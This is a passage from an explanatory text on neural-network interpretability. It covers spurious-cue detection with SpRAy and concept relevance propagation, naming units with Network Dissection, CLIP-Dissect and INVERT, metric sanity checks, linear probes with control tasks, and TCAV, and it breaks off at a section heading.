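The model in the horse case was a Fisher vector classifier, not a neural network. This older design summarises the edge patterns in different parts of an image and feeds the summary to a linear model. It scored 80.5% average precision on horses in the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set, and the researchers compared it with a neural network that scored 81.6%. These scores give no indication that the two models recognised horses differently.

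SpRAy separated four strategies in the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse":

- a horse, usually with a rider;
- a source tag (the watermark) in portrait photographs;
- a source tag in landscape photographs;
- wooden hurdles and other surroundings typical of riding events.

About a fifth of the horse photographs had the tag. The tag probably forms two groups because squeezing portrait and landscape heatmaps into the same square puts it in different places. If so, the number of groups overstates the number of cues. The eigenvalues were also less clear than in the triangle example, with jumps after both the third and the fourth.

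Lapuschkin and colleagues tested the tag's effect by editing photographs. When they removed it from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmaps because they change only the tag.

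Comparing success rates can mislead in cases where the edits do not. Both models did better on horse photographs with hurdles, which suggests that both relied on the hurdles. But the neural network's heatmaps were bright on the horse and the rider's knees, not on the hurdle. Photographs with hurdles often show the horse from the front in mid-jump, which may have made it easier to recognise.

Neural networks can pick up the tag too. *How Much Can I Trust You?* (2020) trained VGG-16 on the same dataset and found high relevance on the tag in a horse photograph, even in a cautious version of the heatmap.

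### Aeroplanes and padding

Researchers had already found the source tag by inspecting heatmaps by hand, so the horse case mainly shows that SpRAy can recover a known problem. The aeroplane case is more impressive because manual inspection of heatmaps from all 20 PASCAL VOC classes had missed the problem.

The neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its edge. For an aeroplane in a clear sky, this added strips of plain blue. The eigenvalues for "aeroplane" had unusually large jumps, and one small group of heatmaps was bright along the top and bottom borders. Apparently the network had learned to use the padding as evidence of an aeroplane.

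Lapuschkin and colleagues then made the images square in five other ways: mirroring the edges, cropping, and filling the strips with sky blue, a random colour or random noise. All five lowered the average "aeroplane" score of aeroplane photographs. Noise lowered it most, and sky blue lowered it less than cropping or a random colour. When they repeated the test on about 4,700 photographs without an aeroplane label, plain strips of a suitable colour raised the score. Strips at the top and bottom had more effect than strips at the sides.

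The model used the padding as well as the aeroplane. On average, most of the relevance still fell on the aeroplanes, which may be why nobody had noticed the borders. But the model could produce false alarms when a camera was pointed at an empty sky.

Lapuschkin and colleagues also applied SpRAy to sequences, using about 95 seconds of play by networks trained on two Atari games. In *Breakout*, where the player knocks out bricks with a ball, the heatmaps from early play formed one large group. Heatmaps from the end of the recording formed a separate group, after the network had dug a tunnel through the wall and was keeping the ball above it. Grouping the screen images instead of the heatmaps produced many small groups, because the images change constantly as the ball moves and bricks disappear.

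### Grouping by internal concepts

Comparing heatmaps pixel by pixel works well for a tag that stays in one corner but badly for a cue that moves around. It also cannot separate two cues that cover the same pixels, such as the colour and texture of a bird's feathers. Using relevance scores from inside the network can help with both problems.

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) extends LRP to produce a separate heatmap for each channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) runs LRP down to a chosen layer, sets the relevance of all but the selected channels to zero, and then continues down to the pixels.

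Suppose a network gives a photograph a "horse" score of 10, and three channels in one layer receive relevance of 5, 3 and 2. The third channel responds to lettering. Propagating only that channel's relevance back to the input produces a heatmap that adds up to 2 and is bright only on the source tag.

Achtibat and colleagues find out what a channel responds to by collecting the images in which it received the most *relevance*. It is more common to collect the images that activate the channel most, but a channel can be active without helping the prediction. In one example, four channels of an image network all responded to buttons. The two channels for round buttons counted in favour of "remote control" and the one for laptop-style keys counted against it, while the reverse was true for "laptop computer".

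They also found a Clever Hans cue that many classes share. In a VGG-16 network, channel 361 responded to the thin white lettering of a watermark on a photograph of a safe. The channel was also relevant in images of whistles, mops, screws and can openers with similar watermarks. But the network used the same channel for a puma's whiskers and the threads of a spider's web, so deleting it could damage good strategies. After switching off the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark one after another, they concluded that the watermark contributed to the "safe" prediction but did not determine it.

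CRP explains one image at a time. To find general strategies, prototype-based grouping describes each image by its list of channel relevances, groups similar lists, and represents each group by a typical example, the prototype. In the horse illustration, the first photograph has the list (5, 3, 2). Two others might have (1, 1, 8) and (2, 0, 8), with the tag in a different corner of each. Their pixel heatmaps look different, but their lists are nearly the same, so they belong to one "lettering" group. If a new photograph's list is far from those of all the prototypes, the network may be using a strategy that the original images did not show.

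This works only as well as the channels separate different features. Channel 361, for example, would group watermarks with whiskers if no other channel in the list separated them. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) splits each explanation among several sets of directions in a layer instead of relying on single channels. The user then inspects one or a few examples of each resulting strategy and can subtract a bad strategy's contribution from the prediction. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) describes another way to suppress a cue, which uses concept activation vectors.

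### When few images break the pattern

A Clever Hans strategy does the most harm on images that break the accidental pattern, such as horses without a tag or cars with one. These images may be very rare in the training data. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) tested whether SpRAy could find them.

The image networks were trained on five datasets, each with two classes and one known misleading cue. Four of the datasets had 1,000 images. In the "symmetric" version of each, the cue matched the class in 98% of images, so each class had 490 images that followed the pattern and 10 that broke it. The fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, was used unchanged because it was small and already had a natural bias.

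The networks learned the cues. On the symmetric version of Squares, the simplest dataset, the network was right on 97.5% of the validation images, which had the same bias, but on only 51.1% of a balanced test set, about as good as guessing.

Delzer and Bender then used SpRAy to label which images had the cue, clustering relevance scores from layers inside the network. The table gives the share of images in each small group that SpRAy had labelled correctly:

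| Dataset | What the network should use | Misleading cue | Correct labels in the two small groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 100% and 82% |
| Smiling | The person's mouth | How opaque a watermark is | 20% and 58% |
| Blond | Hair colour | Gender | No usable labels |
| Camelyon17 | Signs of cancer in tissue | Colour cast from the hospital's equipment | 73% in one class, no usable labels in the other |
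| Follicles | Number of cell layers | Size of the follicle | 76% and 63% |

The Smiling result is worse than it looks. About 96% of SpRAy's labels were right across all 1,000 images, but simply assuming that every smiling face had an opaque watermark and every unsmiling face a faint one would have been right 98% of the time. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the "opaque watermark" group, and only 6 of them belonged there. It did find 13 of the 20 exceptions to this rule, all of which the assumption would miss, but it mixed them with 29 other images.

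Even these labels took a lot of human work. Delzer and Bender tried four automatic clustering algorithms, which almost never produced usable groups, so they mostly drew the boundaries by hand on a two-dimensional map of the images. They also tried many settings and different layers of the network. An intermediate layer worked best for Squares, while later layers usually worked best for the other datasets. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for and doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

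Sometimes the groups followed a cue other than the one under study. In Camelyon17, SpRAy grouped images by a black bar that partly covered a few of them, and in Blond, it often grouped faces by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these mismatches as failures. That seems a little harsh, because the method is meant to find unexpected cues. The black bar appeared in only one class of their sample, so the network may have used it, but they had no labels to check whether it did.

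The test was severe because each class had only ten exceptions and every image in Smiling had the watermark, which varied only in strength. A PASCAL VOC photograph, by contrast, either had a source tag or didn't. Still, medical datasets can be small and strongly biased, and SpRAy would be most useful there.

### When every image has the cue

Grouping has a different problem when a cue appears in every image. In *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification*, Tinauer, Sackl and colleagues (2025) studied networks that distinguish brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from scans of healthy people. Researchers commonly "skull-strip" such scans, using software to remove everything outside the brain. This leaves a sharp edge around the brain, and Tinauer and colleagues suspected that networks rely on it.

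They used 990 scans of patients and 990 of healthy people, and trained the same kind of network on eight versions of them. They removed the skull in four versions and reduced the scans to pure black and white in six, which removes the contrast between grey and white matter but keeps the shape.

With skull-stripping, the networks averaged 81.6% accuracy on the normal scans and between 78.1% and 81.6% on the black-and-white ones. Without it, accuracy on the normal scans was 71.1%. The heatmaps for the skull-stripped scans were brightest near the edge of the brain. Tinauer and colleagues conclude that the networks rely mainly on the brain's volume and outline and hardly on its texture.

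The accuracies show that a network can work without the texture, but not that the network trained on normal scans ignored it. The heatmaps only partly support the claim that it did. Average heatmaps for the normal skull-stripped scans and their black-and-white counterparts had a correlation of 0.51 to 0.58, so the networks were probably not doing exactly the same thing.

Results on scans from the researchers' own hospital suggest that the outline is an unreliable cue. There, the network for normal skull-stripped scans fell to 72.9%, and two of the networks for black-and-white scans fell to 58.5% and 52.2%. The network trained on normal scans with the skull included stayed at about 72%. Skull-stripping had also shifted the measured brain volumes relative to the original dataset, which may explain the drop.

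Tinauer and colleagues also used spectral clustering, but their main evidence comes from retraining the networks on altered scans. Clustering alone could hardly have settled the question, because if every scan in a dataset is skull-stripped, there is no group without the artificial edge for comparison. The cue is also less clearly a mistake than a source tag is, because Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain. A heatmap that is bright at the edge could reflect either a real sign of disease or a side effect of the software.

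### What a person still has to do

SpRAy doesn't name the groups it finds, so a person has to name each one and decide whether what its members share is a legitimate reason for the answer. The aeroplane heatmaps were bright at the borders, which could have meant that the network was detecting padding, the colour blue or a lack of detail. Only the experiment with the six kinds of padding showed that plain areas mattered and that a sky-like colour strengthened the effect.

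Example images make a channel easier to name, but a person still has to choose the name. Achtibat and colleagues say they chose names such as "red spot" and "black eyes" from their own subjective impression of the examples. Two people could reasonably name the same channel differently and so expect different behaviour on new images.

Grouping also cannot reveal a strategy that the data never trigger. If the PASCAL VOC test set had contained no source tags, the Fisher vector classifier would still have classified a tagged car as a horse, but no heatmap would have shown it. A strategy that only a few images trigger is nearly as hard to find. If each heatmap links to its six nearest neighbours, a separate group needs at least seven members, so heatmaps showing a cue that appears in only three photographs will always link to heatmaps that don't show it.

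## Naming single units by comparing them with labelled examples

A network can have thousands of units, and naming each one by hand is slow and subjective. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) automates the naming. It compares the places where a unit is active with the places where people have marked a concept, and names the unit after the concept that fits best.

### From activations to a name

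The method needs images with labels for individual pixels. Bau and colleagues merged several existing collections into Broden and compared each unit with 1,197 of its concepts: colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg counts as "cat", "leg" and "black". Texture and scene labels apply to the whole image.

The procedure for one unit is:

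1. Run every image through the network and record the unit's activation at each position.
2. Set a threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed, counting all positions in all images.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of the labelled image, filling in the values between positions by interpolation.
4. Mark the pixels where the enlarged map reaches the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
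5. For each concept, count the pixels that are in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask, and divide by the number that are in at least one of them. The counts run over the whole dataset, leaving out images with no labels of that kind (such as textures). The result is the *intersection over union* (IoU).
6. Name the unit after the concept with the highest IoU, provided it is above 0.04.

Suppose a unit's mask has 400 pixels, the mask for "dog" has 500, and 150 pixels are in both. The union is 400 + 500 − 150 = 750 pixels, so the IoU is 150/750 = 0.20, five times the cut-off. Yet 250 of the unit's 400 pixels (62.5%) are not on a dog, and 350 of the 500 dog pixels (70%) are outside the unit's mask. For masks this size, an overlap of 35 pixels would be enough to name the unit "dog".

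IoU depends on the size of the concept as well as the quality of the match, so a low IoU doesn't always mean a poor match. The unit's mask is built to cover about 0.5% of all pixels. If a concept covers 10% of them, the IoU cannot exceed 0.05, even if the whole mask lies on the concept.

Bau and colleagues report that changing the cut-off changes how many units get a name, but not which networks have more named units. A cut-off of 0.04 is therefore reasonable for comparing networks, but passing it is a weak reason to trust any particular unit's name.

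### Which networks have units that match concepts

Bau and colleagues asked people to check the automatic names for units in AlexNet, an early image network, which they had trained to recognise scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and decided whether a phrase described most of those regions. Among units that people could interpret, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names in the last convolutional layer, but only 37% in the first. For names written by people, the figures were 91% and 82%. Some disagreements were about the level of description. For example, one unit's automatic name was "crosswalk", but a person had called it "horizontal lines".

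Units in early layers mostly matched colours and textures, while more units in later layers matched objects and parts. Deeper networks matched more concepts, and networks trained on scenes matched more than networks trained on single objects, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. A network trained to add colour to black-and-white images had almost no units that matched colours. Batch normalisation, a technique that rescales activations during training, raised AlexNet's accuracy from 50.0% to 50.5% but clearly reduced the number of concepts its units matched.

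### The rotation experiment

Naming units one by one makes sense only if units match concepts better than other directions in activation space do. Earlier researchers had reported no difference between single units and random combinations of them. To test this, Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another.

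Suppose there are two units, *h*₁, which responds to lamps, and *h*₂, which responds to grass. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives (*h*₁ + *h*₂)/√2 and (*h*₂ − *h*₁)/√2. The first responds to both lamps and grass, and the second responds to grass but not to lamps. Neither has a simple name, but no information is lost, because the next layer could undo the rotation and compute the same output.

The rotation cut the number of different concepts that matched a unit by 80%, and smaller rotations cut it by less. If concepts were spread evenly over all directions, the number should have stayed about the same, so the units in this layer are unusual. But the experiment compares them only with random directions, not with carefully chosen combinations of units like those Lee and colleagues describe.

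### Switching units off

Naming a unit doesn't show that the network uses it, so researchers also test the unit by setting its output to zero and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an early finding that removing units selective for one class reduced overall accuracy no more than removing other units did.

But overall accuracy can hide damage to a single class. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) measured accuracy separately for each class in a VGG-16 network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They ranked the 512 units in its last convolutional layer by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on ski resorts. The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

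| Units removed | Accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 units barely changed accuracy over all 365 classes, which fell from 53.3% to 52.6%. The other classes showed the same pattern. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy on that class to 53.0%.

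These results show that a few units matter a great deal to each class. They are weaker evidence that the units' names are correct, because the researchers chose the units by how much accuracy fell without them and looked up the names afterwards, so the accuracies would be the same even if every name were wrong.

Bau and colleagues tested the names more directly by switching units off and on in image generators, which turn random numbers into pictures. In a generator that draws scenes with churches, they switched off the 20 units with the highest IoU for "tree". Across 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. Nearly half of the tree area remained, so other units must also help to draw trees. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows appeared where trees had hidden them. Switching on 20 "door" units added doors to buildings but almost never to trees or the sky.

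The 2020 study also replaced hand-labelled masks with a segmentation model, which marks the concepts in an image automatically. This allows the use of unlabelled images, but the model's masks for objects had an average IoU of only 23.4%. Even so, some of the resulting names also fit other data. One unit had an IoU of just 0.09 with "airplane", a label absent from the network's training data. A threshold on the unit's activation nevertheless separated aeroplanes from other objects in ImageNet with 85.6% balanced accuracy.

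### Formulas instead of single names

Network Dissection gives a unit one name even if the unit responds to several things. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) combined concepts into formulas with AND, OR and NOT. Their beam search starts with single concepts, keeps the ten formulas with the highest IoU, extends each with one more concept, and repeats.

In a scene-recognition network, the average IoU rose from 0.059 with single concepts to 0.099 with formulas of up to ten concepts. Some increase is inevitable because a longer formula has more ways to fit. The formulas also corrected some misleading names. Network Dissection labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. The longer formula included volleyball courts, baseball fields and tennis courts and reached 0.17, so the unit apparently responds to sports fields in general. Another unit's formula was "cradle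 OR autobus OR fire escape". All three have vertical rails, a concept missing from the labels.

Mu and Andreas inspected 128 units and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while 31% were polysemantic, responding to at least some unrelated concepts. A person still has to make this judgement because, as the rails example shows, a formula can look like a list of unrelated things.

A unit can be easy to describe and still detect an unreliable cue. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that decides whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. The better a formula matched a unit, the less accurate the network was when that unit was active (a correlation of −0.60). The formulas could only describe simple cues (such as "man" appearing in the first sentence but not the second), which are poor evidence of a contradiction. In the image network, the correlation was positive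 (0.31).

The formulas also describe only a unit's strongest activations, so *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides the activations into ranges and finds a formula for each. Beam search can also miss the best formula because it discards candidates early. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) introduces a search that always finds the best formula up to a given length. On Broden, beam search had missed that formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet.

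Among the ResNet units where the two searches disagreed, the average IoU rose only slightly, from 0.073 to 0.077. Formulas with the same IoU but different meanings are more worrying. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. But the dataset has no ball pits in dining rooms, so nothing in it supports this exclusion. The new search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which fits the data equally well without excluding ball pits in dining rooms.

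### Names from outside a fixed list

A formula can only use concepts that someone has labelled. Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, avoided labels by using CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to score how well a text fits an image. Their method has three steps:

1. Have CLIP score every image against every word on a list, such as the 20,000 most common English words.
2. Record the unit's average activation on each image.
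3. Choose the word whose scores across the images best match the unit's activations.

CLIP-Dissect named the units in five layers of a ResNet-50 in under four minutes, while Network Dissection took over four hours on the same hardware. The method ignores where in the image a unit is active, which makes colours and textures harder to identify. It also depends on CLIP's training, so it may not work on specialised images such as astronomical ones.

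Step 3 needs a measure of similarity, and the choice matters enormously. Oikarinen and Weng tested several on the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, where each unit's correct name is known because it stands for one of the 1,000 classes. The table shows how often the method found the exact name:

| Measure of similarity | CIFAR-100 images | Broden images | ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity over all images | 8.5% | 5.7% | 15.9% |
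| Similarity of rank order | 36.3% | 57.5% | 89.8% |
| SoftWPMI | 46.2% | 70.5% | 95.0% |

SoftWPMI uses only the 100 images that activate the unit most and penalises words that would fit many units. In simplified form, the score of a word *t* for a set of images *B* is log *p*(*t* | *B*) − λ log *p*(*t*), where *p*(*t* | *B*) is how likely the word is for these images, *p*(*t*) is how likely it is for any unit's images, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

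CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units using the longer word list and images from CIFAR-100, which contains no dogs or birds. Network Dissection could not do this, since a concept that appears in no image has an IoU of zero. However, when CLIP-Dissect names a unit after something that none of the images show, a user can't check the name by looking at them. Hidden layers are harder to evaluate than the last one. In a sample of 500 units, Oikarinen and Weng found that 65.5% of the names were a good match.

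*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022) introduced MILAN, which writes phrases rather than choosing words from a list. For each of 20,000 units from seven networks, three people looked at the image regions that activated the unit most and described what the regions had in common. MILAN's developers then trained a captioning model on these descriptions. MILAN scores its captions with much the same formula as above, which favours specific descriptions over vague ones. It can produce phrases like "the top boundaries of horizontal objects" that no list of concepts would include.

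MILAN may fail on things missing from its training data. It described a unit that responded to brass instruments, among other things, as "noodle dishes", and one that responded to sea life as "similar color patterns".

The descriptions were still good enough to help repair a network. The researchers deliberately induced a Clever Hans strategy by training a classifier on photographs from ten classes, with the correct class name written in the corner of half the photographs. The classifier's accuracy was 69.9% on images without misleading text, but 58.8% when every test image had a random name in the corner. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Deleting 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points, while using the same procedure to choose units for deletion from all 1,024 raised it by less than one point. The researchers used the misleading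 test images to decide when to stop deleting units. When they didn't use those images for this decision, the gain was 3.1 points.

*LINE* (2026), a more recent system for naming units in image networks, uses a language model to improve its proposed names over several rounds and needs no training on human descriptions.

### Testing a name against chance

When a unit's IoU with a concept is low, the match may be a coincidence. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf and colleagues, 2023) presents INVERT, a method that includes a statistical test for this. INVERT measures how well a unit's activation separates images with a concept from images without it, and it needs only labels for whole images, not masks.

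The measure, AUC (area under the curve), is the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. Suppose two striped images give activations of 5 and 3, and three plain ones give 4, 2 and 1. The striped image has the higher activation in five of the six possible striped-plain pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance would give 0.5. The Mann–Whitney test then gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the concept had no effect on the unit.

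Bykov and colleagues compared INVERT with Network Dissection on output units whose correct names are known. On three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT found the right name for 73% to 87% of the units and Network Dissection for about 19%. Network Dissection was at a disadvantage because these units have no map of positions to compare with a mask, and the masks were made from rectangular boxes around the objects. On two networks that label individual pixels, both methods were right at least 95% of the time.

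A name can pass INVERT's significance test and still describe the unit poorly. INVERT picks the best of 1,473 ImageNet concepts, before considering formulas. If a unit were unrelated to all of them, about 74 would still pass a test at the usual 5% level. With many images, even a weak preference for a concept can be significant. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) applied the same test to names from a different method and confirmed most of them. But one unit named "snowy mountain" was active for 95% of snowy-mountain images and 53% of the others.

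### How the labelled images change the name

INVERT still depends on its labels, and adding a few can completely change a unit's name. When Bykov and colleagues used the ImageNet validation images, INVERT named one unit in a ResNet-18 "African chameleon". After they added 50 images with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, the name changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99. The unit also had one of the three largest weights towards the class "carton", so the network probably uses Chinese text as a cue for cardboard boxes. The original labels could not have revealed this, and a user could not have guessed it from the name "African chameleon".

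In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) measured how much a unit's name depends on the sample of images. They drew 100 random samples from the same collection, with repeats allowed, and named each unit once per sample. Network Dissection's names were more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, which also included abstract words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". They suggest reporting a set of names that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs instead of a single name. This would not have helped with the chameleon unit, because resampling can't add a concept that is missing from the list.

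They also calculated how far a score from a sample can be from its true value. For accuracy (how often the unit and the label agree), the error is at most √(log(2/δ)/(2*n*)) with probability 1 − δ, where *n* is the number of images. For AUC, *n* becomes ρ(1 − ρ)*n*, where ρ is the share of images with the concept. For an ImageNet class, which makes up 0.1% of the 50,000 validation images, the error at 95% confidence is at most about 0.006 for accuracy and 0.19 for AUC. These are worst cases, but they suggest caution about high AUC scores for rare concepts.

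### Sanity checks for the metrics

A precise score is of little use if it measures the wrong thing. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate this with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A unit for pets is active on the dogs and the cat only. Three metrics rate the possible names as follows:

| Name | Share of active images that show the concept | Share of the concept's images that activate the unit | IoU |
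|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first metric gives "pet" the same score as "animal", which is too broad, and the second gives it the same score as "dog" and "cat", which are too narrow. Only IoU scores the correct name, "pet", above all three alternatives.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. The Missing Labels Test removes half of a concept's labels at random, and the Extra Labels Test adds wrong labels until the total doubles. Either change makes the concept a worse description of the unit, so the concept's score should fall. They required a noticeable drop for more than 90% of units, both real and simulated.

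Of 18 metrics, only five clearly passed: IoU, the closely related F1-score, correlation, cosine similarity, and AUPRC, which summarises the two shares in the table over all thresholds. Accuracy failed both tests. When a concept is rare, the unit and the label agree on almost every image only because the unit is inactive and the label is absent.

INVERT's version of AUC failed the Missing Labels Test because its score dropped noticeably for only 53% of real units. Suppose a unit responds strongly to exactly 10 dog photographs out of 10,000. If five of them lose the label "dog", IoU falls from 1 to 0.5. But AUC falls by less than 0.001, because the unit still responds more strongly to the five remaining labelled dogs than to nearly all of the other 9,995 images. This fits Bykov and colleagues' observation that the highest AUC usually went to a single narrow class, which led them to add an option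 to require a minimum share of images.

The tests also weaken some of the earlier evidence from human raters. People who see only a unit's most active images are estimating the first metric in the table, which never detected the extra labels. A picture of a dog fits "animal" as well as it fits "dog", so the raters in the 2017 study could easily have accepted names that were too broad.

Passing both tests is a minimum requirement, and some metrics that pass are better than others. Oikarinen and colleagues checked how well each metric separated right names from wrong ones for units with a known concept, where a perfect score is 1. Correlation scored 0.88, cosine similarity 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81. IoU probably does worse because its threshold reduces each activation to "on" or "off". Cosine similarity is sensitive to a unit's average activation, which makes correlation the safer choice.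 It's a little odd that cosine similarity does well here after doing badly in CLIP-Dissect, but this study used it to check names, while CLIP-Dissect used it to find them.

*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) tries to prevent overly broad names when a model proposes them. It shows the model images that strongly activate a unit, along with similar images that don't. For instance, if a unit responds to dogs in snow but not to dogs on grass, including pictures of both would show that "dog" is too broad.

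## Testing whether a layer encodes a chosen concept

Network Dissection and similar methods start with a unit and look for a concept that fits it. With a probe, a person instead chooses a concept and tests whether a layer encodes it in any combination of units, so the concept doesn't need a unit of its own.

### Linear probes

The basic procedure has five steps:

1. Collect labelled inputs, such as photographs with and without stripes.
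2. Run them through the network and record the activations of one layer, leaving the network unchanged.
3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from the activations *h*. With two labels, it computes *w* · *h* + *b* and answers "striped" if the result is positive.
4. Measure its accuracy on examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat this for other layers and compare.

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They used the image classes themselves as labels. In ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, probe error was 99% on the raw pixels and fell to 94% after the first of 16 blocks, 77% after the eighth and 31% after the last.

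A probe measures how easily information can be read from a layer, not how much information the layer contains. Probe accuracy can therefore rise from one layer to the next, even though a layer cannot contain more information about the input than the layer before it. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of the raw data behind it. The printout contains at least as much information, but a person can quickly recognize the lion only from the photograph.

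They reduced the number of values given to the probe, because early layers can produce millions per image and a probe with that many weights can fit even random labels. They also found that, on handwritten digits, the probe's error fell from 8% to 2% between layers of an untrained network. Good accuracy may therefore owe little to what the network learned.

### Control tasks

A probe can also do well by memorising. Many English words almost always have the same part of speech, so a probe that can identify the word from the activations can learn each word's usual part of speech. It would then do well on new sentences even if the activations encoded nothing about grammar.

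Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure how much a probe can memorise. As a control task, they give every word a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears, and train the same kind of probe to predict these tags. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

Suppose one probe gets 95% accuracy on parts of speech and 60% on random tags, while another gets 97% and 92%. Their selectivities are 35 and 5 points. The second probe is more accurate, but it could have got nearly all of its answers right by memorising, so the first probe's result is better evidence about the representation.

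The real results were similar. On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the control task. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8% on the same two tasks. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units barely changed part-of-speech accuracy, at 97.2%, and raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 points. Dropout, the most popular precaution, did not reliably raise selectivity.

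Selectivity can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probes may be more accurate on the first layer because word identity is easier to read there.

Control tasks have a weakness. They are supposed to be learnable only by memorising, but their tags depend only on the word, and representations encode words. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.5% on the control task. This made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, although other tests had suggested the opposite. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises well or that the layer makes words easy to identify.

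A control task also has to preserve any shortcut that a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would restore a correct answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC still exceeded the controls' by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

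The right kind of probe depends on the question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates whether information is present at all, whether a linear classifier can read it, and how complex a decoder has to be to extract it. A linear probe tests only whether the information can be read linearly, so a more powerful probe may be better for testing whether it is present at all.

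### From a probe to a score for a class

A probe shows that a layer encodes stripes, but not whether stripes matter to the label "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, addressed this with a method called TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors):

1. Collect examples of the concept and a set of random counterexamples. A few dozen of each can be enough.
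2. Fit a linear classifier to their activations in one layer. Its weights, scaled to length 1, are the concept activation vector (CAV) *v*, which points towards the concept's examples.
3. For each image of the class, compute the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, and multiply it by *v*. The result is the *directional derivative*, the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move along *v*.
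4. Compute the TCAV score, which is the share of the class's images with a positive directional derivative.
5. Repeat this with other random counterexamples, typically 500 times, and reject the concept if the average score does not differ significantly from 0.5.

Suppose a layer has two units, *v* = (0.6, 0.8), and five zebra photographs have the gradients (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 0). The directional derivatives are 0.6, 0.8, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. Three of the five are positive, so the TCAV score is 3/5.

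The last step is necessary because a classifier will produce a direction for any two sets of images, even two random ones. The scores of CAVs from random sets scatter around a middle value. Kim and colleagues take this value to be 0.5, while later researchers measured it by fitting CAVs to random images.

The TCAV score counts only the signs of the derivatives, so a tiny effect counts as much as a large one. In the earlier three-unit example, the zebra score was *h*₁ + 2*h*₂ and the third unit tracked daylight. The gradient is (1, 2, 0) for every photograph. The exact direction for daylight, (0, 0, 1), gives a derivative of 0, so TCAV correctly finds no positive influence. But suppose the daylight examples contain slightly more stripes than the random counterexamples, and the CAV is (0.1, 0, 0.995). The derivative is now 0.1 for every photograph, so daylight gets a TCAV score of 1, the same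 as stripes. Changing the counterexamples would not reveal the error if the daylight examples stay the same.

### What TCAV found

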